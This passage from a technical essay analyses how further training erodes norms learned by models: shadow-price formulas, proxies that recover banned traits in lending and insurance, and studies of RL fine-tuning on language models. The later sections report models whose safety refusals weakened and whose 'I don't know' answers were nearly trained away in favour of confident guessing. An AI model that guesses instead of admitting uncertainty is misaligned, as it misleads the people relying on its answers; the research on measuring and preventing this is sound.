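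If training continues without the rule and η is 0.1, the formula predicts that the first step raises *b* by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1² = 0.05. The prediction is exact here because *g* is a straight line. Every later step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.5, so after *t* steps *b* = 0.5(1 − 0.9ᵗ).

| Steps without the rule | Weight on *z* | Loss | Share of lost accuracy back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
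| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.101 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.044 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.015 | 88% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.002 | 99% |

At its initial speed, *b* would have reached 0.5 after ten steps. It reaches only 0.33 because the rate at which increasing *b* reduces error, 0.5 − *b*, falls as the violation grows. Accuracy recovers sooner than the weight does because the first increases in reliance on *z* remove the most error.

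A rule that barely raises the loss can still have a noticeable λ. If the coefficient of *z* in the outcome were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the rule would raise the loss by 0.00125, a hundredth as much, but λ would be 0.05, a tenth as much. The rule would also erode just as fast, because ten steps would still remove 88 per cent of that increase. So the tiny gain in AUC that Coots and colleagues found is weak evidence, by itself, that retraining would leave the lender's ban intact.

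The pull doesn't always weaken as the violation grows. Ramirez and colleagues work through a nonconvex problem with a single parameter *u* between 0 and π/2, where the loss is cos *u* and the constraint is sin *u* ≤ ε. The multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), so it rises from about 0.10 when the limit ε is 0.1 to 1.33 when it is 0.8. With η again at 0.1, a step without the constraint adds about 0.01 to the violation from a limit of 0.1 and about 0.05 from a limit of 0.8. Training a neural network is also a nonconvex problem, so a norm in a network could erode slowly at first and then faster.

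In the worked example, training ends at *b* = 0.5, where it would have ended if the rule had never existed. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) has a similar result for a lender that maximises its utility minus a penalty on the difference between two groups' acceptance rates. When the penalty has no weight, the lender's best policy is to maximise utility alone.

A language model need not lose all its caution when it loses a constraint on harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) considers a model that should be as helpful as possible within a budget for expected harm. The best permitted model multiplies each answer's probability under a reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with a net reward, helpfulness minus λ times harm. Suppose λ is 2, the exponent equals the net reward, and two answers are equally helpful but one is more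 harmful by one unit. The constraint then cuts the odds of the more harmful answer by a factor of e², about 7.4. Without the constraint, the two answers return to their relative odds under the reference model. If that model already avoided the harmful answer, some caution remains, at least until a harmful answer is more helpful.

### Prices measured on real data

To measure a constraint's shadow price, a developer has to solve the constrained problem. Ramirez and colleagues describe a common method. The developer starts with λ at zero and alternates between two updates. The first is an ordinary gradient step on the loss plus λ times the constraint. The second raises λ if the model is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the model is under. If the process converges, λ settles at the shadow price. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues,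 2020) uses a version of this method to train a classifier that should give favourable decisions to two groups at equal rates.

Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The empirical duality gap of constrained statistical learning*, trained a neural network on Adult, a standard dataset of American census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and weekly hours. The constraint limits the average KL divergence between the prediction for a person and the prediction for the same person with the gender changed. The multiplier settled near 0.65. The share of people whose predicted class did not depend on gender rose from about 96 per cent to 99.7 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 per cent. As in the example with the small coefficient, the multiplier was well above zero even though the constraint reduced performance only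 slightly. The 0.65 is in units of loss per unit of divergence, so it isn't comparable with the 0.5 in the worked example.

In *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020), Chamon and Ribeiro set a separate limit for each person in the Adult dataset, which gave each person a separate multiplier. Without the limits, the network's prediction would have changed for about 8 per cent of people if their gender had been different. With the limits, gender made no difference for more than 99 per cent. People who were non-white, born outside the United States or married were markedly overrepresented among the fifth with the largest multipliers. If a developer dropped the limits and kept training, training would probably push hardest on the predictions for that fifth, and the effect might barely show in an average over everyone.

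Having several norms at once complicates what it means for one of them to be free. The loss gradient then balances a sum, ∇*L* = −Σλᵢ∇*g*ᵢ, and one step without any of the constraints changes the violation of norm *j* by about

ηΣλᵢ(∇*g*ᵢ · ∇*g*ⱼ).

The dot product is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. So norm *j* can have a multiplier of zero and still weaken because its gradient overlaps with that of a norm that reduces accuracy. This can easily happen with protected traits. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to study predictions of reoffending, Chamon and Ribeiro found that multipliers vanished for constraints that other constraints already implied. Such a norm doesn't reduce accuracy any further while the others are in force, but it can still weaken if the developer drops them all together.

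Other work on COMPAS shows how much a constraint can reduce a model's sensitivity to protected traits. In *AL-CoLe* (2025), a training method with constraints on gender and race reduced the share of predictions that change with the defendant's gender from 7.6 to 1.5 per cent. In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, the unconstrained model was slightly more accurate than the constrained one and more sensitive to protected traits. None of these experiments removed the constraint and continued training, so they show that rewarding accuracy pulls a model away from the constraint, but not how far the model would move.

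### Where the formula stops applying

The erosion formula assumes that the model starts at the constrained optimum of the loss on which it now trains. A language model that learned a norm as a habit, from example answers or human ratings at an earlier stage, usually starts somewhere else. The norm was never a term in the new loss, and nobody looked for the lowest value of that loss within the norm. For such a model the general form is

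change in *g* ≈ −η∇*L* · ∇*g*.

*GradShield* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for the effect of a single training example on a model's safety score, with an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses a similar approximation to estimate how a change in parameters affects the loss on an example. At the constrained optimum, the two gradients point in opposite directions, which is the worst case for the norm. Elsewhere the angle between them can take any value, and a step may even strengthen the norm. *ASCENT* (2026) uses this by splitting a fine-tuning update into components and suppressing only those that would reduce safety.

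Training can break a norm that is still intact after the first gradient step, so a developer who checks only then can miss the problem. Suppose that *x* and *z* in the worked example instead have a correlation of −0.5, and that the model starts at *a* = *b* = 0, where it obeys the rule and has learned nothing about the task. Now *z* is uncorrelated with *y*, so the first step raises *a* but leaves *b* at zero. Once the model uses *x*, the forbidden feature *z* helps to explain the remaining error, so *b* rises from the second step on and again ends at 0.5.

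Habits also raise a question of measurement. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume a model that begins with exactly the desired behaviour, and they measure the damage as the KL divergence from that behaviour. The divergence is at its minimum at the start, so its slope there is zero. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, the damage is about

½ΔθᵀFΔθ,

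where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly each direction of change affects the model's answers. Even if the new task directly rewards breaking the norm, the damage at first grows with the square of training time. The worked example behaves the same way if *b*² replaces *b* as the measure of violation. The violation is then 0.0025 after one step and 0.009 after two, almost four times as much. The weight itself moves just as before, so whether a norm seems to fail gradually or suddenly depends partly on the measure.

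A constraint measured by something like *b*² may have no Lagrange multiplier. At *b* = 0 the slope of *b*² is zero, and no multiple of zero can balance the slope of −0.5 in the loss. If the limit on *b*² is 0.01, the multiplier λ is 2, and it grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. MIT's lecture notes *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions* give another case in which the best permitted point has no multipliers. The lack of a multiplier doesn't change the gradient step, and the first step still adds 0.05 to *b*.

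Erosion also requires that violating the norm improve accuracy on the training data. The erosion formula uses the accuracy lost on those data by following the norm, so this loss can be positive even for a norm that corrects biased data, as with the arrest records. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examines when fairness constraints make such corrections. Conversely, a norm that reduces accuracy in the world can have no effect on accuracy in the new data if they happen to contain no relation between *z* and *y*.

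When the new data contain no forbidden information, so that *z* is zero in every record, the gradient with respect to *b* is zero and *b* does not change. More generally, in linear regression, gradient descent does not change any component of the weights that is orthogonal to all the new inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) studies how that unchanged component affects later predictions.

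Networks with several layers have no such protection, because their layers change together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) proves that fine-tuning can leave errors on inputs outside the range of the new data. This could undo a norm against using a feature *z*. For example, a network's first layer might compute *x* + *z* and *z*, and its last layer might subtract the second from the first, so that *z* cancels out and the norm is met. Suppose the network is then trained on new records in which *z* is always zero and *y* is 1.2*x*. Training raises the last layer's weight on *x* + *z*, and *z* no longer cancels out. If only that weight changed, from 1 to 1.2, the network would predict 1.2*x* + 0.2*z* for the next record with a nonzero *z*. This is drift, because nothing in the new data rewarded the use of *z*.

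The last assumption is that the step is small. The formula leaves out terms that grow with η², and over many steps the slope itself changes. A norm can therefore weaken even if breaking it does nothing to lower the loss. The gradient of a new task may at first have no component along ∇*g*, but as the model moves, the curvature of the loss can give later steps such a component, much as raising *a* changed the slope for *b* in the correlated example. Springer and colleagues show that the movement along ∇*g* then grows with the square of training time.

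## How a model can obey the rule and still use the information

When a rule raises a model's loss, further training can lower the loss again in two ways. It can break the rule, as in the worked example, where the weight on the forbidden feature *z* grew. It can also leave that weight at zero and recover the same information from permitted features. For example, a lender's model can recover information about race from other columns, and checking that the data has no race column will not detect this.

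### One good proxy or many weak ones

Take the outcome *y* = *x* + 0.5*z* again, and hold the weight on *z* at 0. Now add a permitted feature *q*, with mean zero and variance one, that is independent of *x* and has a correlation of 0.8 with *z*. It has no effect of its own on the outcome. If *z* were race, *q* might be a postcode. The model predicts *x* + *cq*, and its loss is

½(0.25 − 0.8*c* + *c*²).

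At *c* = 0 the slope of this loss is −0.4, so gradient steps raise *c*. The loss is lowest at *c* = 0.4, where it is 0.045, compared with 0.125 without *q*. The proxy therefore restores 64 per cent of the lost accuracy, which is the square of the correlation. The predictions also depend on *z* again. A person whose *z* is one unit higher gets a prediction that is 0.32 higher on average, compared with 0.5 if the model could use *z* freely.

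The proxy also reduces what the model would gain by breaking the rule. With *c* at 0.4, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on *z* is −(0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8), so λ falls from 0.5 to 0.18. If the developer then drops the rule and keeps training with the same step size, the first step raises the weight on *z* by 0.018 instead of 0.05, and after ten steps the weight is about 0.13 instead of 0.33. The rule can therefore seem to survive retraining well because the model already gets most of that gain through the proxy.

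Weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose that *k* permitted features each have a correlation of only 0.3 with *z*, and that their errors are independent. The best combination of them restores this share of the lost accuracy:

0.09*k* / (1 + 0.09(*k* − 1)).

| Number of weak proxies | Share of lost accuracy back | Remaining cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 0.114 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.084 |
| 18 | 64% | 0.045 |
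| 50 | 83% | 0.021 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.011 |

Eighteen of these features together are as useful to the model as *q* was, and each gets a weight of only about 0.06, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would find nothing alarming. With real features, it would take more than eighteen because their errors overlap. For example, a school's name adds little to a postcode if both lead to wrong predictions about the same people.

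The extreme case is a perfect proxy, which Davies and Douglas discuss for sentencing tools and define as a combination of variables that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending. Adding race would then change nobody's risk classification, so the ban's multiplier is zero. Davies and Douglas argue that a machine-learning tool with enough data will probably learn some proxy for race and may learn a perfect one. Older tools have fewer variables from which to form a proxy. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, for example, uses twelve variables that people selected.

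This can happen, but it doesn't always. In the lending data of Coots and colleagues, the model without race still underestimated defaults among Black borrowers, which it would not have done if the permitted variables had contained a perfect proxy for race.

A better proxy can sometimes narrow the difference between groups instead of widening it. Davies and Douglas imagine a racial group whose members are poorer, which raises reoffending, but have stronger family ties, which lower it. A tool that measures only poverty exaggerates the group's risk. A perfect proxy would capture both effects and reduce the difference.

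### Recovering traits from text

A language model usually receives text, where there is no column to delete. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) tested how much simple methods can infer from text. They used Reddit comments by people who had stated their sex, age, country or personality type elsewhere on the site. They turned each comment into a list of numbers with an existing embedding model, then trained logistic regressions and decision trees to predict the commenter's traits. The final evaluation covered more than a million comments.

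The classifiers were scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier finds more members of each group and mislabels fewer others. Compared with always guessing the most common group, they gained an average of 0.25 both for the author's sex and for whether the author was American, and 0.24 for whether the author was under 25. The gains for personality traits were between 0.20 and 0.23.

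These gains are smaller than they sound. In a sample split evenly between two groups, always guessing the same group scores 0.33 and tossing a coin scores 0.50. A gain of 0.25 brings the score to about 0.59, only modestly better than the coin. Agarwalla and Sayer tested only combinations of trait and forum that had looked promising in earlier runs, and they did not test race. Some of the success required no subtle inference, because people discussing their finances sometimes say they are single men.

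Still, many weak signals can add up here too. If a classifier identifies an author's sex correctly from 59 per cent of comments, and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 comments will be right about 80 per cent of the time. A chatbot may receive far more than 25 messages from one user, and it can interpret text much better than a logistic regression. A counterfactual invariance test that swaps "woman" for "man" in a prompt therefore shows only whether the model reacts to that word, since the rest of the message may still reveal the writer's sex.

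### Car insurance after the European ban

The European Union's ban on pricing insurance by sex shows how much of the prohibited information proxies recover in practice. In the *Test-Achats* ruling of 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The ban applied to new contracts from 21 December 2012.

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, estimated what insurers could do under the ban by fitting a pricing formula to about 36,000 car liability policies from one German insurer in 2011. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 more than comparable women. Refitting the formula without sex as a variable lowered the correlation between its premiums and the real ones only from 0.838 to 0.836.

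Either other features had replaced sex or sex had mattered little for most drivers. To find out which, they used a method the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011. It first fits the formula with sex included, so that the weight on engine power, for example, reflects only what engine power itself adds. It then charges everyone the average effect of sex, regardless of their own sex. Any difference between these premiums and those from the formula that omits sex comes from other features acting as proxies for sex.

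For middle-aged drivers the two sets of premiums were almost identical. The largest difference was for young women, who would pay noticeably less under the formula that merely omits sex. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and women's 59, and the correlation between sex and engine power was 0.31, the highest in the data. By the squared-correlation rule, a proxy that weak recovers less than a tenth of the effect of sex. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.6, about 30 per cent of the gap due to sex remained after sex was removed, close to the 36 per cent predicted by the rule. Aseervatham and colleagues add that insurers could easily strengthen the proxies by letting the weight on each feature vary with the driver's age.

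Early prices after the ban suggest that proxies restored little of the old difference. The price-comparison service Uswitch (2013) compared quotes for more than 20,000 drivers and found that within a month the gap between men's and women's premiums had narrowed from 14 to 2 per cent, and quotes for women aged 17 and 18 had risen by 50 per cent. Gil-Bazo (2016), in *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?*, cites a conflicting study by another service, GoCompare, which found an average rise of only £9 for women aged 17 to 20 over the year to November 2013. Neither study separates proxy effects from ordinary differences in what men and women drive.

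Insurers may also have adjusted to the ban later by giving more weight to occupation. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* describes an index of British premiums that suggested this. The credit-rating agency Fitch replied that occupation is a valid factor because insurers can use it to infer a person's driving habits and lifestyle.

Proxies also seem to have had a limited role in American mortgages. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default. A machine-learning model can affect racial groups differently by inferring race from other variables, or by fitting complicated relations between permitted variables and default more closely. They conclude in their VoxEU summary that the closer fit was the main source of unequal outcomes.

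### What it costs to remove a proxy

Engine power is probably both a cause of accidents and a clue to the driver's sex. To represent such a feature, let *q* have an effect of its own, so that *y* = *x* + 0.5*z* + 0.3*q*, with the same correlation of 0.8 between *q* and *z*. A model that merely omits *z* gives *q* a weight of 0.7, of which 0.3 is the feature's own effect and 0.4 stands in for *z*. The developer can then choose between several remedies:

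| Method | Prediction | Loss | Average rise in prediction per unit of *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use everything | *x* + 0.5*z* + 0.3*q* | 0 | 0.74 |
| Omit *z* | *x* + 0.7*q* | 0.045 | 0.56 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | *x* + 0.3*q* | 0.125 | 0.24 |
| Decorrelate from *z* | *x* + 0.3*q* − 0.24*z* | 0.274 | 0 |
| Delete *q* as well as *z* | *x* | 0.290 | 0 |

Omitting *z* loses far less accuracy than other ways of complying with a ban, but it leaves three-quarters of the original difference. Pope and Sydnor's method removes only the part of the weight on *q* that stands in for *z*. The method makes predictions worse, so an insurer has no commercial reason to adopt it unless a regulator insists. The method also requires the insurer to collect *z*, the information the ban covers.

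Deleting every proxy is the bluntest remedy. The online textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* describes it as usually unworkable, partly because developers can't always anticipate which patterns will reveal the trait.

DeDeo (2016), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, proposes correcting a model's predictions so that they no longer correlate with protected traits at all. Let *s* be the outcome, *u* the permitted features and *w* the protected ones. DeDeo looks for the distribution that makes *s* independent of *w* while staying as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the original. The solution is

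Pr′(*s*, *u*, *w*) = Pr(*s*, *u*, *w*) × Pr(*s*) / Pr(*s* | *w*).

The correction lowers the predicted probability of an outcome for a group in which it is unusually common, and raises it for a group in which it is rare. Suppose two groups are equally large, 30 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B default, and a model gives one applicant from each group a 45 per cent chance of default. The correction lowers the estimate for the applicant from group A to 32 per cent and raises the estimate for the applicant from group B to 65 per cent. Two people with the same estimated risk now get very different scores because of their group, which is what a ban on considering race forbids.

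DeDeo accepts that such corrections may lead to more unpaid mortgages and wasted scholarships, but does not report how large the loss is. He regards total decorrelation as a short-term solution, useful mainly as a benchmark for other methods. It also has exceptions, since nobody thinks fairness requires giving men and women equal prenatal care.

A developer who wants to avoid using race in decisions can use it during training but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examined methods of this kind that aim to equalise outcomes. When permitted features correlate with the protected trait, these methods still treat the groups differently through those features.

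Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, also uses group data only before deployment, but aims to make individual features less revealing. Sharma works at Upstart, an American lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on it. The framework begins with a test of a feature's *proxy capacity*, meaning how well the feature reveals membership of a group. The test divides the feature's values into regions and finds the region where the group's share of people is largest. It flags the feature if that share reaches

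*T* = *Bπ* / (1 − *π* + *Bπ*),

where *π* is the group's share of the whole population and *B* is the strength of evidence that the developer chooses to count as too much. If *π* is 20 per cent and *B* is 19, the threshold is about 83 per cent. Looking for the most revealing region catches proxies that an average would miss. In one synthetic dataset, the group made up 91 per cent of a small region, yet the feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02.

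Sharma adds a correction to a flagged feature, calculated from each person's other features, rather than deleting it. In census records from California, education was a proxy for the racial category "some other race", whose members made up about 12 per cent of the population but 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma. Removing education lowered an income-prediction model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One setting of the correction reduced the largest group share from 29 to 16 per cent and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that removal would have lost.

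The test checks features one at a time, so a set of weak proxies like the eighteen above could pass it, as Sharma acknowledges. The correction could also fail, because the final model receives both the corrected feature and all the other features used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could learn to subtract the correction and recover the original feature, and training for accuracy would reward it for doing so.

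Sharma suggests applying the same idea to language models by screening messages for signs of group membership and rewriting them before the model reads them. Sharma cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues in which language models made worse decisions about speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. Rewriting a message in standard English might prevent that but could also change its meaning, and researchers have not tested the approach extensively.

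### Whether using a proxy breaks the norm

European law lets insurers use some proxies for sex but not others. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) allow factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". Car insurers may price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but not by body size or weight. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives shoe size as another unlawful proxy. It warns that even charging builders more because they crash more often could be indirect discrimination, since most builders are men.

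One way to apply the Commission's test is to fit a model that includes sex and see whether the other feature still improves the predictions. In the first example, *q* would fail because its weight would fall to zero, while in the second it would pass with a weight of 0.3. But the guidelines don't specify how much weight a permitted factor may have, so an insurer that omits sex could pass the test and still give *q* a weight of 0.7.

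Whether a proxy defeats a norm's purpose depends on why the norm exists. Suppose men have more accidents only because they drive more, and the reason for ignoring sex is to judge drivers by their own conduct. An insurer that replaces sex with recorded mileage then serves the norm's purpose, and its predictions may improve. The American ban on using pre-existing conditions exists to pool costs, so a health insurer that inferred illness from shopping records would defeat the ban's purpose, however accurate the inference. Hellman's test is whether the proxy results from injustice. By that test, a postcode that reflects past segregation would be suspect even if it revealed nobody's race.

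Davies and Douglas consider what several accounts of why racial discrimination is wrong imply about using a perfect proxy for race. If discrimination is wrong because it penalises people for things they can't control, leaving out race achieves little, since most sentencing tools also use factors such as age and parents' offending. If it is wrong because of how it distributes harsh sentences, using a perfect proxy is exactly as bad as using race, because it classifies everyone the same way. Some harms, such as humiliation, depend on what people know, so a hidden proxy might cause less of them. But hiding the basis of a sentence conflicts with the principle that the state should be open to public scrutiny.

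Davies and Douglas also consider the view that discrimination is wrong because it expresses disrespect. They imagine a town whose residents despise everyone from the neighbouring town, without knowing that all their neighbours are Black and that earlier racism drove their families there. Once these facts become widely known, continuing to shun the neighbours expresses racial contempt, even if nobody mentions race. Davies and Douglas think that continuing to use a sentencing tool after learning that it contains a perfect proxy for race could express the same disrespect as using race openly. If so, withholding race from the tool would not make its use less wrong, and it would be harder to object to corrections like DeDeo's merely because they use race.

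## Rewarding correct answers: what survives and what does not

A model has fewer ways around a norm against guessing than around a ban on using an input, because it can only answer a question or decline to. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards a wrong answer no less than an "I don't know", which works directly against that norm.

### Where training ends under a KL penalty

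The first-order formula describes how a norm starts to weaken. With a KL penalty of weight β, a developer can also calculate where training would end if it ran to the optimum. Take a single prompt. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives response *y*, π(*y*) the probability after training, and *r*(*y*) the expected reward. Training maximises

Σπ(*y*)*r*(*y*) − βΣπ(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

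Now give each response the weight *w*(*y*) = exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Write *E*[*w*] for the average weight over the reference model's responses, and define a new set of probabilities:

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*)*w*(*y*) / *E*[*w*].

Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *E*[*w*]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log *E*[*w*] − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best model. Training to the optimum multiplies the probability of each response by exp(expected reward/β) and rescales the results so they add up to one.

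The effect on any behaviour follows directly. Let *s*(*y*) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the behaviour's frequency is *E*[*sw*]/*E*[*w*], where both averages are still over the reference model's responses. Since *E*[*sw*] = *E*[*s*]*E*[*w*] + Cov(*s*, *w*), the frequency changes by

Cov(*s*, *w*) / *E*[*w*].

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) derive both results in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They present the second as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof gives the exact change and its direction. A behaviour becomes rarer to the extent that responses showing it receive less reward than the model's other responses to the same prompt. If every response receives the same reward, the weights are equal, the covariance is zero and nothing changes.

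Suppose a model abstains on 40 per cent of questions of a given kind, its guesses on the rest are right 30 per cent of the time, and β is 0.1. An abstention has a reward of 0 and a weight of 1, while a guess has an average reward of 0.3 and a weight of e³, or about 20.1. The average weight is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 20.1 = 12.5, and the covariance between abstention and weight is 0.4 − 0.4 × 12.5 = −4.6. Abstention therefore falls by 4.6 / 12.5 = 0.37, from 40 per cent to about 3 per cent.

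A developer can prevent this by giving some credit for abstaining. If the credit is *a* and a guess is right with probability *q*, training multiplies the odds of abstaining by exp((*a* − *q*)/β).

| Credit for abstaining | Abstention at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 64% | almost 100% |

The credit for abstaining that leaves the abstention rate unchanged equals *q*, the chance that a guess is right, whatever β is. A weaker penalty only makes the rate change more when the credit is above or below *q*. Deducting λ points for each wrong answer has a similar effect. A guess then earns *q* − (1 − *q*)λ on average, which is more than abstaining earns if *q* is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

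The example assumes that the model can't tell its right guesses from its wrong ones. On a single problem with a fixed answer, the right answer earns 1 and has weight e¹⁰, about 22,000, so training to the optimum would teach the model that answer. Abstention would then fall below 1 per cent even with a credit of 0.4, which would be acceptable because the model would no longer be guessing. The norm is at risk on questions where the model can't learn the answer but can still learn that guessing earns more reward on average than abstaining.

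### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

The formula predicts that refusals of harmful requests should survive training on mathematics. A math answer checker gives no reward to any response to a request for a poison recipe, so all responses have equal weight.

Cho and colleagues tested this by comparing six models before and after RLVR. All were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had 7 or 32 billion parameters. Five were trained on mathematics and one on coding. Most were trained with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

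Cho and colleagues then gave every model 1,418 unsafe prompts from five collections. The largest, BeaverTails, supplied 1,000 prompts on many kinds of harm. The others covered hate speech (178), controversial topics such as immigration (40), physical safety (100) and harmful questions (100). One automatic judge rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and another decided whether the response was harmful. After RLVR, the average rating fell by 0.019, which is too small to distinguish from no change, and the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised that share by 25 percentage points.

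The averages for RLVR combine gains and losses, as the results on BeaverTails show:

| Starting model | Trained on | Harmful responses before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 26% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (GRPO) | 63% | 53% |
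| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 63% | 38% |

All of the average improvement comes from the two runs that started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised model that rarely refused before training. Over the full set of prompts, the other four models gave harmful responses about 2 percentage points more often after training. The rise for the 32B model on BeaverTails is several times its margin of error. So the models mostly kept refusing, but Cho and colleagues are too generous when they describe the outcome as "maintained or improved" for the models that had learned to refuse.

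Two of these runs also put little pressure on the models to change their refusals. Cho and colleagues trained 7B and 32B Instruct models on mathematics, but scores on grade-school problems barely changed, going from 91.4 to 90.4 per cent for the 7B model and from 95.5 to 95.6 for the 32B model. The KL penalty probably did not protect the refusals, because its weight was 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in expected reward changes the relative odds of two responses by a factor of 22,000 at the optimum. Training stopped early, so the models may never have come near that optimum, but a penalty this weak would allow almost any change that the reward favoured.

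### Abstention after training on mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that the same kind of training nearly eliminated abstention. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A right answer earned one point, and any other response, including "I don't know", earned nothing.

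The tests used questions that have no answer. Some were word problems written by people, and others were factual questions, such as where all the aliens are. A third set was competition problems that another model, o3-mini, had altered to make them unanswerable. In one problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, o3-mini replaced that range with "some positive integers".

The norm was already weak before training, when the models abstained on up to about a fifth of these questions on average. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 per cent of the word problems before training and 8 per cent afterwards. The other three models ended at 0 or 1 per cent.

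Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10 per cent of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Abstention recovered in three of the four models:

| Model | Word problems: standard training | With 10% unanswerable | Factual questions: standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
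| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The remedy lowered accuracy somewhat on problems that do have answers. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school problems, the loss ranged from nothing for the 1.5B model to 5 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the loss was between 3 and 10 points, though that test has only 40 problems.

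Making 1 per cent of the problems unanswerable did little. The 1.5B model needed 30 per cent, which raised its abstention on unanswerable questions to about 90 per cent with no visible loss of accuracy. At 50 per cent, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 per cent for Llama.

The models must have been able to recognise unanswerable problems for the recovery at 10 per cent to happen. A model that could not recognise them, but could solve half of the answerable ones, would earn an average of 0.1 points per problem by abstaining and 0.45 by answering, so by the formula it would stop abstaining. The high rates on factual questions are harder to interpret, because Shi and colleagues did not test factual questions that have answers. A model that abstains on 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions may also have become reluctant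 to answer ordinary ones.

### Whether the reward explains the difference

A natural explanation for the two results is that the reward affected abstention but not refusal. When a model said "I don't know" on a hard problem, it earned nothing, while its other attempts sometimes earned a point. It had no reason to refuse a mathematics problem as harmful, so training never rewarded or penalised refusal. If this is right, training eroded abstention, and changing the reward for abstaining should change the outcome.

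The 10 per cent remedy supports this, but it changed the training questions as well as the reward, so the effect can't be attributed to the reward alone. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions the same and varied only the reward. It used multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one. The reward for abstaining varied between training runs.

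| Credit for abstaining | Granite: right | Granite: wrong | Granite: abstains | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 45% | 49% | 7% | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| −0.5 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% | 46% | 7% | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 10% | 41% |

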